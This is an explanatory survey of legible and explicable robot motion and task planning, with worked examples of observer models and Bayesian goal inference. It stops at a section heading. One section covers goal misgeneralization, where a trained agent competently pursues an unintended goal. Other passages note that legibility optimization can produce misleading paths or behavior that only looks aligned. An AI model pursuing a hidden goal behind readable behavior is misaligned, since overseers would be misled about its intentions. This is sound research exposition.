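# Legible and explicable robot behavior as a way to make an agent's intentions readable

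## Observers, goals and the three meanings of readable behavior

Legible motion lets an onlooker work out early what a robot is about to do. In explicable planning, the robot chooses the actions an onlooker would expect. Roboticists want both for robots that work alongside people, such as those clearing a table in a home or welding a part in a factory, because a robot's movement is sometimes the only signal people get from it. The two techniques share a few concepts, and one example can introduce nearly all of them.

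A red bottle and a green bottle stand close together on a table, with the red one on the left. A robot hand is reaching for the green one. The person beside the robot wants to pick up whichever bottle it leaves, so she would like to know as soon as possible where the hand is going. She is the observer, a term that also covers the mathematical model of her in the robot's software. The robot's goal is to grasp the green bottle, and its trajectory is the path the hand follows over time from its start to that goal. Most robot motion is what Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, calls functional: it reaches the goal without hitting anything and takes no account of who is watching.

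A robot that takes the observer into account when planning needs a numerical model of how she expects a hand to move toward a bottle. A cost function provides this by assigning a number to every possible trajectory, with lower numbers for more efficient motion. If she expects the hand to travel straight to the bottle, the function can be the length of the path. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use the cost function to represent what the observer expects the robot to optimize, rather than the energy or time the movement takes. Different observers can expect different motions. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people with no technical background how a two-armed robot named HERB would reach for a bottle in a scene like this one, they got five different paths. One person had the hand coming down from above, and another thought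 HERB would push against the second object for support.

The cost function is part of the observer model, which is the robot's or the designer's assumption about which goals the observer is considering and how she infers one of them from what she sees. In the bottle scene, the model includes only two goals, the red bottle and the green bottle. It leaves out the possibility that the hand is about to sweep both bottles onto the floor, so that possibility gets zero probability whatever the hand does.

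### From action to goal, and from goal to action

People who watch someone act make two kinds of inference, which the psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call action-to-goal and goal-to-action. If you see a man pour beans into a grinder and conclude that there will soon be coffee, that is action-to-goal inference. If you already know he wants coffee and expect him to fetch water and heat it, that is goal-to-action inference. At the table, the observer makes the first kind when she infers from the hand's movement so far which bottle it is reaching for. She makes the second when she believes the green bottle is the goal and predicts how the hand will move.

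An observer can infer a goal from an action or predict an action from a goal, but neither inference has a unique answer. A friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and the pouring itself may not show which. Someone who wants coffee could likewise start in many ways, including by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely call both inferences inverse problems, because the evidence allows too many solutions and the observer needs an additional assumption to narrow them down. One such assumption is the principle of rational action, which holds that agents take efficient means to their goals, given the constraints of the situation. The observer can use it to predict the most efficient way of reaching a known goal, or to look for an end state that an observed movement would bring about efficiently. Csibra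 and Gergely compare this to vision, which interprets shading as if light came from above and so distinguishes bumps from hollows correctly unless the light comes from below. Similarly, an observer who assumes efficiency goes wrong when the actor is inefficient or when she does not know the actor's constraints.

There is decent evidence that people reason like this, and from an early age. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months and found that they looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The effect is modest (0.29 standard deviations), the evidence on publication bias is mixed, and the pool includes balls that hover in midair as well as agents that take needless detours. A single experiment in *Young Children's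 Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* bears more directly on efficiency. In it, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour to its object than when it went straight there. The evidence from adults is more detailed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people a dot moving through a small maze and asked them, at various points, how likely each of three marked goals was. While the path was the shortest route to two of the goals, people divided their judgments between those two, but one step toward either was enough for them to decide. When the wall had a gap in it and the dot went around anyway, people rated the goal just beyond the gap as less likely, as if reasoning that an agent heading there would have taken the shortcut. A model that assumes roughly efficient planning and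 works backward from the path to the goal closely matched these judgments. Because the viewers were given three goals to choose from, the experiment does not test whether they would have thought of a fourth.

### Legible, predictable, explicable

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of motion. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it from the motion quickly, confidently and correctly. Predictable motion matches the motion that an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

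Predictable motion is not always legible, though several roboticists had assumed it was. Suppose a hand reaches for a green bottle on a table that also holds a red one. If the bottles are at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach is both predictable and legible, because the hand is plainly not going for the red bottle. If they are side by side, the straight reach is still predictable, but most of it is also a nearly straight path to the red bottle, so the observer stays undecided until late. Swinging the hand out to the right, away from the red bottle, makes the goal clear early, but an observer would not have predicted that path. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. We make some effort to write clearly for other people, but a friend who opened our diary would expect the usual scrawl.

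The movement that is most probable given a goal is not always the one that makes that goal most probable to an observer, because inferring a goal and conveying one are different problems. An observer sees a movement and compares the goals that could explain it. A robot planning legible motion starts with its goal and searches for a movement that distinguishes it from the other goals the observer might infer.

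The third term comes from task planning, where behavior is a sequence of discrete actions and the observer may have mistaken beliefs about the robot. A plan is explicable to the extent that it resembles the plan the observer would expect, given her beliefs about the robot and its task. Suppose the robot's elbow would hit a shelf if the hand went straight for the green bottle, so it first moves the red bottle aside and comes in from the left. The extra step is sensible, but it looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know how the arm bends. The plan is therefore inexplicable to her, even though she can see which bottle the robot ends up with. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, make the same point with a robot that takes a longer route because its protruding arm might strike a wall.

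The word "predictable" has different meanings in the two literatures. Dragan's "predictable" is close to what planning researchers call "explicable". Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan predictable when an observer who knows the goal can tell which steps will come next.

| Property of the behavior | Dragan's word | Word in Chakraborti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The observer can infer the goal from it | legible | legible, or transparent |
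| It matches what the observer expects, given the goal | predictable | explicable |
| It leaves little doubt about the remaining steps, given the goal | no separate word | predictable |

The last two rows describe different properties. If a robot has two equally short ways around an obstacle, either is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one it will take. A robot might also open with a bizarre move that leaves only one way to finish. The observer could then foresee everything that followed, even though she never expected the plan as a whole. Even within planning research, some work treats explicability and predictability as two measures of the same thing. From here on, "predictable" has Dragan's sense.

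### Goals that designers give and goals that training produces

The definition of legible motion includes the word "correctly", so there must be a fact about what the robot's goal is. In classical planning, the designer provides that fact. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a planning problem as a theory of the domain, a current state and a goal state, all of which the designer enters. Anyone who doubts that the hand is reaching for the green bottle can check the goal state in the input.

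Even in this setting, as Chakraborti and colleagues note in passing, explicable behavior depends on the goal the observer thinks the agent has, which may not be its actual goal. The agent could be pursuing something else and achieve the expected goal along the way. Legibility has the same problem, since the goals the observer is choosing from may not include the real one. This matters little for a planner, because its real goal is recorded and a designer can compare it with what the behavior suggests.

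A trained agent has no file that states its goal. In reinforcement learning, designers assign a score, called the reward, to outcomes they like, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that its actions earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns its next action, and nobody writes a goal into it.

Suppose the robot hand learned this way, with a reward for grasping the green bottle, and the green bottle happened to stand on the right in every training session. "Grasp the green bottle" and "grasp the bottle on the right" then require the same movements and earn the same reward. When the hand reaches right, the observer concludes that its goal is the green bottle, and every grasp she sees supports this conclusion. If someone later swaps the bottles, the hand reaches right just as smoothly and picks up the red one.

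The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to pursue, here the green bottle. The learned goal is the one that best accounts for what the trained agent does across situations, including unfamiliar ones, and here it is the bottle on the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these the intended objective and the behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues produced it in simple video games. In one game, the agent ran past the coin that had earned it all its reward. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) gives a compact formal version. Write R for the intended reward and R′ for some other reward. The agent behaves as a maximizer of R′ in both the training environments and the new ones,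 but a maximizer of R would behave the same way only in the training environments.

Goal misgeneralization, by definition, requires competence. A robot hand that gropes at the air after the bottles have changed places has lost its skill, and researchers class that separately, as a failure of capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that improving a system's model of the world should reduce failures of capability but could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

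*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a fairly weak definition of what it means for a network to have a goal. The network's behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior, and the network does not need to represent the goal internally or desire it. A learned goal in this sense summarizes the network's behavior, so observers may always have to revise it after seeing how the network behaves in a new situation.

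A researcher who wants to know what a trained agent has learned is therefore in much the same position as the woman at the table. Langosco and colleagues come close to saying so. In their formal treatment, they use Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each candidate goal from the agent's trajectories, and one of the likelihoods they suggest, the maximum entropy model, is the one Dragan and Srinivasa assume for their human observer. This is action-to-goal inference, so it depends on a list of candidate goals and an assumption about how agents act.

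Inferring an agent's goal from its behavior is more complicated when someone has shaped that behavior to be readable. If designers optimize the behavior so that an observer quickly and confidently infers the intended goal, it may reveal the goal the agent really has, or it may only resemble the behavior of an agent with the intended goal.

Formal theory can establish what follows from readable behavior if the model of the observer is right. Experiments with people, who first judged recordings and later worked beside a robot or walked past it, test how accurate that model is. Experiments on concealment matter because a robot can use the same model to inform an observer or to mislead her. In nearly all of this work, the experimenters know the robot's goal from the start. When the goal is in doubt, the evidence has to come from experiments on training and from tests that put a trained agent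 in a situation where its possible goals call for different actions, as swapping the bottles does.

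## How a robot computes motion that reveals its goal early

The robot hand in the bottle scene needs a path to the green bottle that lets the woman at the table guess its goal as early as possible. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe computing such a path as getting to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". They already had a formula that scores how legible a finished trajectory is, and in this paper they used it to search for trajectories with high scores.

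### From expected motion to an inferred goal

An observer who already knows the goal expects the robot to follow the trajectory that minimizes the cost function C. If C measures path length, that trajectory is the straight line to the bottle.

A path that bulges a centimeter to one side would hardly astonish her, though, so the model should not treat it as impossible. Dragan and Srinivasa let the probability of a trajectory fall exponentially as its cost rises:

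P(trajectory | goal) ∝ exp(−C(trajectory))

Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less probable, so two extra units make it about 7.4 times less probable. This exponential relationship comes from the principle of maximum entropy, under which the chosen distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond a given average cost.

Now suppose she does not know the goal. The hand has left its start S and reached some point Q, and she has seen the path between them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate goal G:

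P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The last term is the prior, meaning how probable she thought the goal was before the hand moved. The other term is the share of all trajectories from S to G, weighted by probability, that begin with the piece she has seen. Costs add up along a path, so this share splits into a factor for the observed piece and a factor for everything that could follow it:

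P(path so far | G) = exp(−C(path so far)) × (total weight of all paths from Q to G) ÷ (total weight of all paths from S to G)

Each total is an integral over infinitely many paths, which is hard to compute for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it with Laplace's method, which relies on most of the weight lying close to the cheapest path. Write V(Q→G) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The total weight is then roughly a constant times exp(−V(Q→G)), and if the cost is quadratic the constant is the same for every goal and drops out. That leaves

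P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q→G)) ÷ exp(−V(S→G))

The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly. The cost of the path so far, C(path so far), is the same whichever bottle the hand is heading for, so it cancels when the probabilities of the goals are made to add up to one. With equal priors, the probabilities depend only on each goal's value of V(S→G) − V(Q→G). This is the amount by which the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching the goal, which one could call the hand's progress toward it.

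### The two bottles in numbers

The start is at (0, 0), the green bottle at (1, 10) and the red one at (−1, 10). The cost is path length and the priors are equal. Path length is not quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation here, but the example is easy to work through.

Both bottles are 10.05 units from the hand's starting point. Halfway along the straight path to the green bottle, at (0.5, 5), the hand is 5.02 units from the green bottle and 5.22 from the red one, so it has made 5.02 units of progress toward green and 4.83 toward red. The difference of about 0.20 gives odds of exp(0.20), or 1.2 to 1, in favor of green. The observer's probability for green is therefore 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

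If the hand instead goes through (3, 5), it is 5.39 from the green bottle and 6.40 from the red one at that point. It has made less progress toward the green bottle than it would have on the straight path (4.66 against 5.02), but its progress toward the red one has fallen much more (3.65 against 4.83). The difference between the two is now 1.02, so the odds favor green by about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 0.73. The whole path is 11.2 units long, 12% longer than the straight one.

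| Halfway point | Length of whole path | Extra length | Probability of green there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 5) | 10.05 | none | 0.55 |
| (2, 5) | 10.48 | 4% | 0.68 |
| (3, 5) | 11.22 | 12% | 0.73 |
| (6, 5) | 14.88 | 48% | 0.82 |
| (20, 5) | 40.26 | 301% | 0.87 |

Small detours raise the probability most for the distance they add. Going through (2, 5) adds 0.13 to the probability and makes the path 4% longer, while moving the halfway point from (6, 5) out to (20, 5) adds only 0.05 and makes the path nearly three times as long. Under this cost function, the probability can never exceed 0.88, however far the hand swings out, because the bottles are two units apart and the hand's distances to them can't differ by more than that. Even when the hand is touching the green bottle, the probability is only 0.88. This odd result comes from the arbitrary choice to count one unit of length as one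 unit of cost. If each unit of length counted as five units of cost, the straight path would give 0.73 at the halfway point and the path through (3, 5) would give 0.99. The scale of the cost function therefore represents how strictly the observer is assumed to expect the robot to be efficient.

### Scoring a whole path and improving it

A single halfway point is not enough to judge a trajectory, since the observer is guessing all the way along. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement:

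Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end. With this weight and a steady speed, the straight path to the green bottle scores about 0.54 and the path through (3, 5) about 0.63.

The robot starts from the predictable trajectory and improves it by gradient ascent. It stores the trajectory as a list of waypoints, computes which way to shift each one to raise the score fastest, moves them all a little, and repeats. A penalty on large changes keeps each new trajectory close to the last and spreads a shift at one waypoint to its neighbors, so the path bends smoothly.

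With two goals and equal priors, the shift that a waypoint at position q calls for is proportional to

f(t) × P(green) × P(red) × (slope of V(q→red) − slope of V(q→green))

The difference between the slopes points in the direction that makes the red bottle less efficient to reach than the green one. The product of the two probabilities is largest when the observer is undecided, so the pull in that direction is strongest where the path is ambiguous. In the bottle scene, the hand swings out to the right. Animators call this exaggeration, one of the twelve principles associated with Disney, and Dragan points out that nobody programmed it into the robot.

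The designer supplies the true goal G* as an input. If someone entered the red bottle as G* while the hand still had to finish at the green one, the same method would search for a misleading path.

### Exaggeration without end

In their own examples, Dragan and Srinivasa used half the sum of squared velocities as the cost instead of path length. This cost is standard in motion planning because it encourages smooth movement. It also makes V easy to compute, since the lowest-cost trajectory to a goal is a straight line at constant speed, and its cost grows with the square of the distance.

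When the hand is at horizontal position x, at any height, its squared distance to the red bottle exceeds its squared distance to the green one by (x + 1)² − (x − 1)², which is 4x. Each further unit to the right adds the same amount to the log odds of green, so the probability of green keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it. At every waypoint, the gradient points in the direction from the red bottle to the green one, and it is never zero at any finite distance. The optimizer can therefore always raise the score by moving the hand farther out, and Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that it can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

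The runaway happens because effort already wasted counts equally under both hypotheses and cancels out, even when the hand has wandered two meters off to the right. The modeled observer considers only those two hypotheses, so all her probability has to go to one bottle or the other. A real person would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or was after something else, and when Dragan and Srinivasa showed people such extreme paths, many more of them did suspect that it was heading for neither goal.

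Their remedy is the trust region. The optimizer still maximizes legibility, but only among trajectories with C ≤ β, where β is the most unpredictability the designer will allow. The procedure works as follows:

1. The robot takes an ordinary uphill step. If the new trajectory costs less than β, the step stands.
2. If the trajectory has reached the limit, the robot removes from the step the part that would raise the cost, and keeps the part that improves legibility at the same cost.
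3. Because this calculation treats the cost as locally linear, the trajectory can drift slightly past the limit. A small correction brings it back to β.

When the cost reaches the limit β, this amounts to maximizing Legibility − λC instead of Legibility alone, with λ just large enough to keep the cost at β. In the path-length example, a β of 11.3 would allow the detour through (3, 5) but rule out the one through (6, 5).

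The trust region keeps the robot away from paths for which the observer model is probably wrong, but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it does not correct the model. The mathematics does not determine β, so they found a workable value by testing paths on people. They suggest that a robot could learn β for each user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

### What the scene allows

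How much the robot has to exaggerate depends on how ambiguous the scene is. If the two bottles stood at (5, 10) and (−5, 10), the straight path would give the green one a probability of 0.97 at the halfway point, so exaggerating would add little. With the bottles at (0.5, 10) and (−0.5, 10), that probability would be only 0.51. Shrinking the whole scene by half halves every difference in path length, so a short reach needs more exaggeration than a long one with the same layout.

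A goal that lies between two others is harder to reveal early, and sometimes no available movement will do it. If a third bottle stands at (0, 10) and is the true goal, its probability halfway up the straight path is 0.34, hardly more than the one in three it started with. Sending the hand through (2, 5) lowers that to 0.33 and makes the right-hand bottle the most likely goal, at 0.46. Any swing to one side suggests the bottle on that side, so the most legible path is the predictable one, and it isn't very legible. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same with their own cost function.

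An observer expects the hand to keep clear of a vase, so the cost function C should include a penalty for coming close to it. When Dragan and Srinivasa added such a penalty, the optimizer moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because this distinguished the true goal from the other one. Clearance is part of what the observer expects, and legible motion departs from expectations whenever doing so helps reveal the goal. A designer who needs the hand to stay ten centimeters from the vase should therefore impose that as a separate constraint.

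Obstacles also make the computation harder because the robot usually has to approximate V. Without them, V has an exact formula under the squared-velocity cost, and the optimization runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. The score can also have several local peaks, so the path that gradient ascent finds may depend on the initial path, and starting from the predictable path does not guarantee the best result.

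C is still the least certain component. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that earlier methods all used hand-engineered observer models, and proposes learning the model from labeled examples instead. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest either learning C from the observer's demonstrations or familiarizing her with how the robot moves.

### An observer who sees from one side

So far the modeled observer has known exactly where the robot's hand is at every moment. A person sitting beside the robot can't always tell, because a swing to the right may run almost directly along her line of sight, which makes it hard to see.

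To handle this, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, project the trajectory and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees and compute the cost C there. They leave the rest of the method unchanged. Seen from the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the robot now exaggerates its reach for that bottle upward. Someone who saw the full three-dimensional path would find this motion less legible than the sideways swing, even though the two have the same cost.

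They also let an object hide part of the path. While the hand is hidden, the observer can estimate its position from how long it has been out of sight, but its actual path cannot affect her guess, so the gradient there is zero. The robot therefore moves nearly straight while hidden, which lets it exaggerate its motion more where she can see it. Once the hand reappears, the model's probability for each goal no longer depends on the path it took while hidden. *Legibot* (2024) takes a related approach for service robots that bring things to people. Its legibility cost leaves out any part of the path outside the person's field of view, and a second cost encourages the robot to stay within view.

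Online participants tested the viewpoint method by watching clips that stopped partway, guessing the goal and rating their confidence. They found the adapted paths significantly more legible than paths planned for an all-seeing observer, both with the occlusion (94 usable responses) and from the side view (196). In the side-view test, though, the path swung upward and had to come down again, and several participants thought at that point that the robot was changing its mind. By contrast, the model observer's probability for green in the bottle example only rises on the way back from (3, 5).

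With a simulated robot arm (278 responses), participants guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the motion took their viewpoint into account and 20% when it did not. Even the higher figure is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two bottles. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that arm motion alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

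### Plans instead of paths

A robot that fetches supplies or stacks blocks chooses among discrete actions, so its plan has no waypoints to adjust. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend legibility to tasks written in PDDL, a standard language for describing which actions are possible and what each one changes.

Their model observer scores each candidate goal by dividing the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan that also contains the actions she has seen. If the first plan has ten steps and the second has twelve, the ratio is 0.83. A ratio of 1 means that the actions so far fit an efficient pursuit of that goal. The model turns the ratios into probabilities with an exponential, much as Dragan and Srinivasa do with costs. A plan is more legible the closer these probabilities come, on average over its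 steps, to certainty about the true goal.

Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. They score each plan as its legibility minus γ times its cost, and pick the plan with the highest score. They also allow the observer's model of the task to differ from the robot's. In their example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot computes legibility on the commander's map, and its legible plan crosses some obstacles to stay away from rooms it is not going to.

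As in the two-bottle scene, the pursuit of legibility can run away, because in some tasks a robot can keep raising its legibility score by repeating a loop of actions. With γ at zero, plans for stacking blocks scored 2.4 times as high as the most efficient plans but were more than six times as long. A γ of 0.1 removed the problem but also nearly all of the gain in legibility. The middle setting, 0.01, worked well for a delivery task, where plans were 17% longer and scored 43% higher. It worked less well for the blocks, where plans were two and a half times as long and scored only 24% higher. In intrusion detection, one of the nine kinds of task, no setting improved legibility when the observer could see every action in full.

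All of these scores, including the 43% gain, come from the model observer. Persiani and Hellström leave open whether people would find the plans more legible.

### Learning to move expressively

Gradient ascent returns a single trajectory that is as legible as the limit allows. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, instead let the user choose how legible the path should be. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of whatever it trained on, in this case paths. They generated a varied set of curves toward each goal, scored them for legibility and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). After training, a user picks a number on that scale and the network produces a matching path, which a second network turns into robot actions. The middle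 setting, 0, is meant to give the predictable path. Because 0 is the middle of the ranking, its path will be close to the straight one only if the training curves bend about equally toward and away from the other goal.

The scoring rule in this work is simpler than the one Dragan and Srinivasa derived. It places a bell-shaped probability distribution around each goal and compares how well each goal accounts for the hand's position at each point along the path. The logarithm of the odds then depends on the difference between two squared distances, as it does with the squared-velocity cost, so this rule also rewards ever wider swings. The training data prevents this because Shi and colleagues drew the curves within fixed bounds, and a network that imitates the curves is unlikely to exceed them. The bounds serve the same purpose as β, although nobody based them on what an observer would tolerate.

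*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between legible and efficient motion based on the scene. The system draws an ellipse between the robot and its goal and checks whether another possible goal falls inside. If one does, a small added network steers the motion toward the most legible fifth of the training examples. Otherwise, a different added network steers it toward the most efficient fifth. With this steering, a measure of distance from the wrong block rose from 0.52 to 0.70 in an ambiguous block-reaching scene, while path efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In an unambiguous scene, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

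Both projects measured legibility with formulas rather than human judgments. The distance measure is rather crude. It adds up the hand's distance from the wrong goal, with more weight on early moments, but doesn't account for the right goal, so a hand that drifted away from both blocks would score well. Both groups plan studies with human participants.

### Scoring one step at a time

Planning a complete path in advance is no use when a person is steering at the same time. This is the situation in shared autonomy, where someone with a motor impairment moves a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps once it has worked out what they want. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea of legibility to single movements. For each small movement the arm could make next, their robot compares how probable the movement would be if the person wanted the object it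 has inferred with how probable it would be under the most easily confused alternative:

log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most confusable other goal)

The robot adds a multiple of this score to a measure of how close the movement brings it to the goal, then picks the direction with the best total from a cone around the direct route. The cone and the closeness measure limit how much the robot exaggerates its motion. The robot takes a larger share of control as it grows more confident and gets closer to the goal. If the person lets go of the joystick, it takes over completely.

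When a robot assists a person, its motion reveals its guess about that person's goal, and the guess can be wrong. In a simulation with two targets close together, each trial paused halfway so that the 20 participants could say which target they thought the robot had inferred. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high one. Their ratings of how well they had worked with the robot rose from 4.25 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to about 7 with either weight. The high weight did no better than the moderate one, and some participants found it too assertive. In a test with a real arm and 15 participants, legible assistance cut joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer.

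Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident in a wrong guess. They warn that legible motion, combined with the robot's larger share of control, could make that guess more noticeable and harder for the person to ignore.

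## How a planner matches what an observer expects

Explicable planning, unlike legible motion, keeps the robot's behavior close to what the observer expects. The observer usually knows the goal already, often because she set it, and the robot has to reach it in a way that makes sense to her.

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Standing there may well use the least battery power, but hardly anyone would expect it.

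### Two models of one task

A planning model lists the starting state, the goal and the available actions, along with each action's preconditions, effects and cost. Explicable planning uses two such models, the robot's own model of its task and the model the observer attributes to the robot. The second covers the observer's beliefs about what the robot can do, what each action costs and what state the room is in. The robot can at best estimate this model, because it is in the observer's head.

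Suppose the robot's own model gives standing at the window a cost of 2 and closing the blinds a cost of 5. The observer doesn't think about batteries. To her, closing the blinds costs 1 and blocking the window costs 8, because the robot can do nothing else all afternoon. The robot's best plan then looks absurd to her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) gives the general condition for this:

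cost of the robot's best plan in the observer's model > cost of the observer's best plan in the observer's model

It may seem that the robot should simply plan with her model. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, explain why it can't: the plan she expects may be impossible for the robot, or far too expensive. She might expect it to close blinds that its gripper cannot hold. The robot therefore searches among the plans it can actually carry out, for the one that minimizes

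cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer expects

The designer chooses the weight α. When α is zero, the robot ignores the observer's expectations, and as α rises, it gives up more efficiency to meet them. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the distance as how far the robot's plan is from the closest of the plans the observer would accept.

A designer of legible motion also has to guess what people expect, but can get quite far by assuming that they expect a hand to move fairly straight. Designers have no similar default assumption for tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the same movement can give very different impressions if the robot is holding a knife instead of a cup. Most of the effort in explicable planning therefore goes into estimating the distance between the robot's plan and the plan an observer expects.

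### Learning which actions seem to serve a purpose

Zhang and colleagues don't try to write the observer's model down. They assume that people make sense of a plan by grouping its actions into larger tasks, such as picking up a cup, and they ask people to do this grouping explicitly. If someone cannot connect an action with any task, she leaves its label empty. The score of a plan is then

explicability = number of actions with a task label ÷ number of all actions

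In their example, a rover on a grid has to put something in a storage area and observe two locations. The rover drives to a nearby box and loads it, which an observer would label "collect". She now expects it to drive to the storage area. It heads elsewhere, which is a little surprising, but a location to observe lies in that direction, so she can label the move "observe". Then the rover drives back to where it was. The score drops because she has no label for this move.

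A statistical model called a conditional random field learns from many labeled plans to predict each action's label from the action, the state it leads to and the neighboring labels. The robot can use the trained model to choose among finished plans or to guide its search during planning. To guide the search, the planner roughly completes the plan from every state it could reach next, predicts the labels for the whole sequence, and moves toward states likely to lead to a good score and a low plan cost. It repeats this at each step.

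Zhang and colleagues first tested this in simulation, using a program as the labeler. To make the rover behave oddly, they gave it extra goals, which were locations to visit that the labeler had no information about. The search still found plans that fitted the known goal better, scoring significantly better than those of an ordinary planner. In the runs where they reported plan length, the search favored plans whose next task was easy to guess, which also raised explicability. These plans averaged 24.6 steps, slightly more than the 23.1 steps otherwise needed.

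They then used a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones. With one heavy block and two light ones on the table, the plan that takes the least effort is to stack the light blocks on the heavy one, while the explicable plan moves the heavy block. Training used only 23 hand-labeled plans, expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the objects. People could assign a purpose to more of the actions in the resulting plans than in the least-effort ones.

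In their survey of the field, Chakraborti and colleagues object to the labels because people can assign a task to an action without having expected it. Anyone who sees the room go dark could label the actions of the robot at the window "darkening the room", and the plan would get a perfect score although nobody expected it. The labels measure whether an action makes sense once it has happened, which is a weaker property than matching an expectation. Chakraborti and colleagues also doubt that a model trained on many people's labels will suit any one of them, since people expect very different things of a robot doing a task.

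### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues write down the observer's model. For a simulated self-driving car, they asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 said it should signal before changing lanes, so the model includes that rule. It omits the answers to two questions on which the drivers disagreed. The expected plans are the optimal plans in this model.

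The planner compares a plan for the car with the expected plans in three ways. The action distance looks only at which actions occur:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in either plan)

The causal link distance applies the same formula to the links between actions, where one action brings about a fact that the next one requires. The state sequence distance compares the situations the two plans have reached at each step. If one plan is longer, each of its leftover steps counts as a complete mismatch.

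A lane change shows why one distance isn't enough. Drivers expect the car to switch on its signal and then edge across in three moves. Suppose it edges across first and signals at the end. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is zero. But the car's position and signal both differ between the plans after each of the first three steps and match only after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 0.75.

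None of these distances measures how strange a plan seems to a person, so Kulkarni and colleagues had the drivers mark every action in 40 plans as explicable or not. They then trained a regression model to predict the fraction of explicable actions from the three distances. The best model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in the car scores and 75% in a second task with a delivery robot. A linear model accounted for only 54% and 31%, so people don't seem to judge strangeness by anything like a weighted sum of the distances. The 90% probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because the drivers who scored the plans had also supplied the answers that went into the observer's model.

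The learned score then guides the search for a plan. The score can rise or fall as actions are added. A car that turns into a parking space and stops has done nothing odd, but the plan's score drops if the car then switches on its turn signal. This means a partial plan with a poor score may still lead to the best complete plan, so the planner can't stop at the first solution. Kulkarni and colleagues' method, called reconciliation search, keeps looking for better plans until it has exhausted all loop-free plans below a cost limit. In seven of 13 test problems for the car, the most explicable plan had a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan. In the other six the costs were equal, but a planner that considers only cost could instead choose a strange-looking plan with the same cost.

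In the delivery task, the robot could carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, which saves a trip but risks spilling the drink on the device. The observer's model penalized this, so the explicable plan took two trips. The observer was right about the risk, which the robot's cost function had left out. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish what people expect a robot to do from what they want it to do, but they admit that the two are sometimes hard to separate. In this case, matching the observer's expectation also served her preference.

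An observer's expectations can also change while she is watching. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) assumes that every few actions the observer reconsiders what a sensible robot would do from the current state. Once the rover has made its pointless turn, she expects a good plan from where it is now, rather than the plan she had in mind at the start.

### Correcting the observer's model

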